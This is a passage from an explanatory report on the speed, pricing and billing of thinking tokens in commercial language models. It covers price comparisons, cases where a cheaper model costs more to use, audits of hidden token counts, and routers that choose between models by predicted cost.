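tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, that is about 2.95. If one pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as one pass of the large model, a round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so generation is about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil's fuller model gives a 66% increase in speed for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B, at about the same cost per token. The method requires extra arithmetic, and the work on rejected tokens is wasted. It also works less well when the next token is hard to guess.

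Running several attempts side by side instead of one long one can also save time. Kim and colleagues tested both approaches on questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. When an agent repeatedly reviewed and revised its own work, increasing the time from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds raised accuracy by four percentage points. From 56 seconds, it took another 269.5 seconds to gain four more points. When a different agent explored 16 options at each step instead of one, accuracy rose by 14.4 points and the average wait fell by 196 seconds.

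The parallel agent needed more memory and made more simultaneous calls to the model, which leaves less capacity for other users. Separate attempts also can't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the previous result, such as tracking five cups as they are swapped.

Customers can also pay for speed. OpenAI offers a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra at twice the normal price, which makes most sense when a person is waiting, and half-price options called Batch and Flex for work that can wait. OpenAI doesn't explain on its price page how fast mode works, but one way would be to put fewer requests in each batch. The chips would then have less cache to read and less data to exchange before each token, but fewer customers would share the cost of the hardware.

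## Prices, bills and the choice of when to think

Developers who use a commercial model through their own software usually pay by the token. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and thinking counts as output even when the customer never sees it.

### How thinking appears on a bill

Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request has 1,000 input tokens and gets a 300-token answer.

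| | No thinking | 6,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| Thinking | $0 | $0.060 |
| Answer | $0.003 | $0.003 |
| Total | $0.005 | $0.065 |

The request costs half a cent without thinking and 6.5 cents with it, thirteen times as much. If thinking raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points, each additional right answer costs $0.06 / 0.05 = $1.20, which is very little for repairing a company's software but far too much for sorting an email.

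Anthropic charges for a model's full thinking but returns only a summary, so the number of output tokens on the bill won't match the text in the response, according to its 2025 guide *extended thinking*. The charge is the same if the developer asks Anthropic to leave out the summary. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, also charges for thinking as output tokens.

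Companies report thinking tokens differently. According to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), OpenAI includes thinking in the output count, while Google lists thinking and output separately for Gemini and charges the output price for both. Comparing only the two "output" figures therefore makes Gemini look cheaper than it is.

If a model reaches its output limit while it is still thinking, the customer gets no answer, but OpenAI still charges for the input and the thinking. In OpenAI's pro mode, the model does more work on each question, and OpenAI charges for all of that work at the model's normal token prices.

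Agents' bills are more complicated because agents send their growing history back to the model at every step. In the agent runs whose cost *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) estimated, 80% to 99% of the prompt tokens came from stored results that the company could reuse. Companies set separate prices for storing and reusing this text. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's storage price as $12.50 per million tokens for 30 minutes. For requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input price and raises the output price, which covers thinking tokens, by half. One plausible reason is that the server has to read a larger cache for every token it writes.

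### The premium on each token

The first reasoning models cost more per token and used more tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared the input prices of reasoning and non-reasoning models in four quarters.

| Quarter | Reasoning model | Its price per million tokens | Average non-reasoning price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | o1-preview | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
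| Q1 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

Du argues that the premium came from market power, since DeepSeek could not have sold reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. R1's price shows that a company could offer reasoning tokens cheaply, but it is weaker evidence of what o1 cost to run, because o1 was a different model.

The table doesn't show a lasting fall either, because the premium returned a quarter later. It also uses only one reasoning model per quarter and compares input prices, although thinking tokens are output. The non-reasoning averages are so low that they must include many small, cheap models. Du elsewhere gives GPT-4o's price in May 2024 as $5, which would make o1-preview three times, not 83 times, as expensive as OpenAI's main chat model.

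Prices for a single model are better evidence. Google at first charged two output prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $0.60 per million tokens without thinking and $3.50 with it, as a user noted in the forum question *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?* Google later replaced them with a single price of $2.50, which Allan quotes from the price page in *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?* This removed the premium for thinking partly by making answers without it more expensive. For the request in the first example, the output charge with thinking fell from 2.2 to 1.6 cents, while the charge without thinking more than quadrupled, from 0.018 to 0.075 cents.

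In June 2025 OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, to $2 per million input tokens, the same as its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. By early 2026 the large providers generally charged their ordinary output price for thinking tokens. For a model with both modes, the extra cost of thinking now depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes.

### When the model with the lower price costs more

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 12 tasks and compared the costs of every pair on each task. In 32% of these 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

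The first version of the study, which had nine tasks and used GPT-5.2, shows how a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved the same AIME problem with answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Including the answers, GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents, and Gemini produced 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, which cost 3.7 cents.

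The same thing happened on a larger scale with Claude Opus 4.6, whose output price was $25 per million tokens. It used 24.2 million thinking tokens on the nine tasks, which cost $605. Gemini 3 Flash used 208.7 million, for $626. When Chen and colleagues left thinking tokens out of the bills, the average number of reversals per task, out of 28 pairs of models, fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

The total for each model hides large differences between tasks. These are the costs of running each complete test:

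| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | $68.67 | $16.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $253.47 | $176.47 |
| AIME | $6.19 | $3.13 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | $51.17 | $162.59 |
| MMLU-Pro | $35.15 | $219.47 |

Gemini was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on five of the nine tasks. Its higher total comes from LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, and without those two it would have cost 41% less than GPT-5.2. A customer with a different mix of work could therefore find Gemini cheaper overall.

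In the study's most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite a lower list price, but Haiku ran with thinking off. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which ran with thinking on. Chen and colleagues also define the list price as the input price plus the output price, although few real bills cover equal numbers of input and output tokens, and they ran each model at only one reasoning setting.

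Open-weight models can lose their price advantage in the same way. Nous Research found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions.

A model with a higher price per token can still cost less to use. If a new model costs 2.5 times as much per token but uses 70% fewer tokens, the bill is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 times the old one. At that price, the new model saves money only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens as the old one.

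List prices still matter when they differ more than token use does. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Claude Fable 5.1's prices for input, output and storage were 2.5 times those of Opus 5.5. Fable read fewer tokens but still cost more, partly because it reused less stored text. GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more tokens than OpenAI's Astra at max effort but cost a fifth as much. Prompt tokens varied only sevenfold between the study's agents, so prices explained most of the range in cost.

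### One question, several bills

The cost of answering the same question can vary widely, even with the same model. Chen and colleagues sent each AIME problem six times to three models. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest gap, with GPT-5 Mini, was 9.7 times.

A higher effort level doesn't always cost more, either. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* estimated the cost of having models score conversations. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 716 thinking tokens at medium effort and 417 at high, so 1,000 calls cost $2.81 at medium and $1.91 at high. The estimate used only 20 conversations, so a few unusually long reasoning traces could explain the difference.

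A bill is also hard to judge without knowing how many answers were correct. Moon divides the total cost, including the cost of wrong answers, by the number of correct ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Fable's total bill was $5.78 higher, or $2.89 for each of its two additional correct answers. Each model tried each problem only once, so a second run might give a different gap.

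Fable's bills were also very uneven. Half of its calls cost less than about 10.5 cents, but the most expensive cost $1.99. Someone who tested it on a few problems could easily have underestimated the average.

### Tokens that customers can't count

A customer who receives only a summary of the thinking has to trust the company's token count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes the simplest way a dishonest company could overcharge, which is to report more tokens than the model wrote. The company could also pad the hidden text with useless tokens. The answer would look the same to the customer either way.

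Publishing the thinking would help but wouldn't fully settle the token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A company's software might treat "reasoning" as one token or as two, "reason" and "ing".

Researchers have proposed two ways to audit the count while the thinking stays hidden:

- *CoIn* (2025) has the company commit to its hidden tokens by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint of them. An auditor then checks the number of tokens and whether samples of the hidden text are relevant to the answer.
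- *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates how long the thinking should have been from the question and the answer. An auditor can then flag bills that are far from the estimate.

Some services show the thinking but leave it uncertain how the text was split into tokens. For these, Velasco and colleagues propose a statistical test of the token counts a company reports over many requests.

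Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three methods and found that a dishonest company could overcharge and still pass. Each relies on evidence that the company supplies or can influence. Estimating the length also has a further problem. Honest bills for the same question vary so much that an auditor who accepts the normal variation must also accept a good deal of overcharging.

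Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the company doesn't control. That evidence could come from secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the calculation, or a third party that reruns the request. The researchers show through experiments what a company could do, but they don't accuse any company of doing it.

Counts can also be wrong by accident. In July 2026 two developers reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company was billing them for far more tokens than its models had generated. One of them runs a site where language models play chess, so each answer is a few characters long. For one move, OpenAI's records listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the output charge was $7.00, but the reasoning and the move should have cost about 32 cents. The developer calculated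 that two days of use had cost about $320 instead of $36.

The other developer had set a limit of 16,384 tokens. The model stopped exactly at the limit, but the record showed 273,250 output tokens, which is strong evidence of a counting error. The developers suspected that OpenAI's software was adding the running total again after each section of reasoning. An OpenAI employee asked for details of the requests and passed the reports to a specialist team.

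The developers could detect the discrepancy because their answers were very short and OpenAI reported reasoning tokens separately. If both numbers had been wrong by the same amount, the developers could not have detected the error from the record.

### How ChatGPT chose for its users

Most people who use a chatbot don't pay by the token. The company that runs the chatbot bears the cost of thinking, so it has a reason to decide when the model thinks.

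OpenAI tried to automate the choice of when to think when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Until then, users had picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o and o3. GPT-5 combined a fast model and a reasoning model with a router, a program that chose between them for each message. Its choice depended on the kind of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals such as which responses people preferred and when they switched models.

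The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within a week OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

Altman also published the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. It had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Before the change, then, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, although they were paying for access to one. The increase shows how much a default matters, though some of it may have come from curiosity about a new product. It doesn't show that the router sent the right questions to a reasoning model.

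In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching between models for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept automatic switching. Wired reported, citing an unnamed source, that automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to combine the two models into one. Adaptive thinking has since given developers much of the router's function within a single model.

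### Predicting the cost before choosing a model

Developers can build their own routers. A router that tries a cheap setting first and starts again after a failure needs a way to check the answer. A prediction-based router chooses one model before any model answers, so it needs no check and the developer pays for one attempt.

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, use this rule: for each question, pick the model with the highest value of

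V × p − c

where V is what a correct answer is worth, p is the model's estimated chance of being right, and c is the estimated cost of its reply.

In an invented example, a correct answer is worth 10 cents. A cheap model has a 60% chance of giving it and costs half a cent, so its expected value after cost is 10 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 5.5 cents. A strong model has a 90% chance and costs 2 cents, for a value of 7 cents, so the router picks the strong one. On another question, the chances are the same, but the strong model would think for so long that it costs 8 cents, while the cheap one costs 1 cent. The cheap model is now the better choice, with a value of 5 cents against 1 cent for the strong one. A router that assumed the strong model's usual cost of 2 cents would have wrongly picked the strong model.

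To estimate p and c, Milios and Pal use a small model with 4 billion parameters, which they call the scout. The scout takes about 19 to 28 milliseconds on an H100 to read the question, and it writes nothing. Simple formulas then use the scout's internal activity to predict each larger model's chance of answering correctly and the number of tokens it will use. Milios and Pal fitted these formulas to problems that all the larger models had already tried.

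The router chose among five options: DeepSeek V4 Flash and the two gpt-oss models at different effort levels. Milios and Pal compared it with a router that used the same predictions of success but assumed each model always wrote its typical number of tokens. At equal accuracy, predicting the number of tokens saved 9% to 33% on eight of nine sets of problems. Perfect knowledge of the costs would have saved 29% to 61%. On the ninth set, where the answers are short programs of similar length, there was almost nothing to save.

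These results are compatible with the large variation that Chen and colleagues found between repeats, because the differences between questions are much larger. On LiveCodeBench, a question near the long end of a model's range took 11 to 121 times as many tokens as one near the short end, depending on the model. For most models, at least 70% of the variation in length came from the question, and the same questions tended to take many tokens with every model. A customer can therefore predict fairly well which questions will be expensive, even though any single bill remains uncertain.

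Difficulty alone is not enough to predict the cost. Harder problems usually produced longer replies in mathematics and programming, but on MMLU-Pro difficulty explained less than a fifth of the variation in length.

The router's savings depended on having a cheap option that could solve a good share of the problems. Without gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8% to 6.5%. Routing also didn't beat the best single model on accuracy. On seven of the nine sets, the router's most accurate setting scored 0.2 to 2.7 points lower.

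Predicting the cost helped much less when Milios and Pal repeated the experiment with five non-reasoning options. Some of the options' replies were long for reasons that weren't apparent from the question. A small Llama model, for example, got stuck repeating itself on 9% to 12% of mathematics problems.

The non-reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct still reasoned when the prompt asked for code only. On hard programming problems, it put its reasoning into comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. On 9% of the problems, it continued until it reached the limit of 16,000 tokens. Its longer replies were 142 times as long as its shorter ones, by the same measure as before. A customer who picks a model labelled non-reasoning to keep bills small may therefore still pay for reasoning, and a count of thinking tokens would not include it.

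### Who appears in usage records

Customers' choices are another source of evidence. In December 2025 OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. Reasoning models accounted for almost none of the tokens at the start of 2025 and for more than half by the end of the year.

Reasoning models can account for a much larger share of tokens than of requests. If one request in ten goes to a reasoning model and uses ten times as many tokens as each of the others, the reasoning model accounts for 10 of every 19 tokens, or 53%. This is one reason OpenRouter's figure is so far above Altman's 7% and 24%, which are shares of people.

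The two sets of figures also cover different groups. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models. Its records leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' own apps, businesses that buy directly from those companies, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Altman's figures cover only ChatGPT.

Usage also depends on what companies offer. The share of ChatGPT users who reached a reasoning model rose when OpenAI introduced the router, although their questions had presumably not changed much. Customers can't switch thinking off in most of the leading models, so reasoning models may gain share because customers have no alternative.

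Bills and usage records show what people pay and choose, but not whether a question needed thinking. Finding that out requires running the same questions with thinking on and off. When Milios and Pal did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 22.1 percentage points, depending on the test, and the model wrote 11 to 33 times as many tokens. A customer who left thinking on would have paid for it on every question, even on the test where it helped least.
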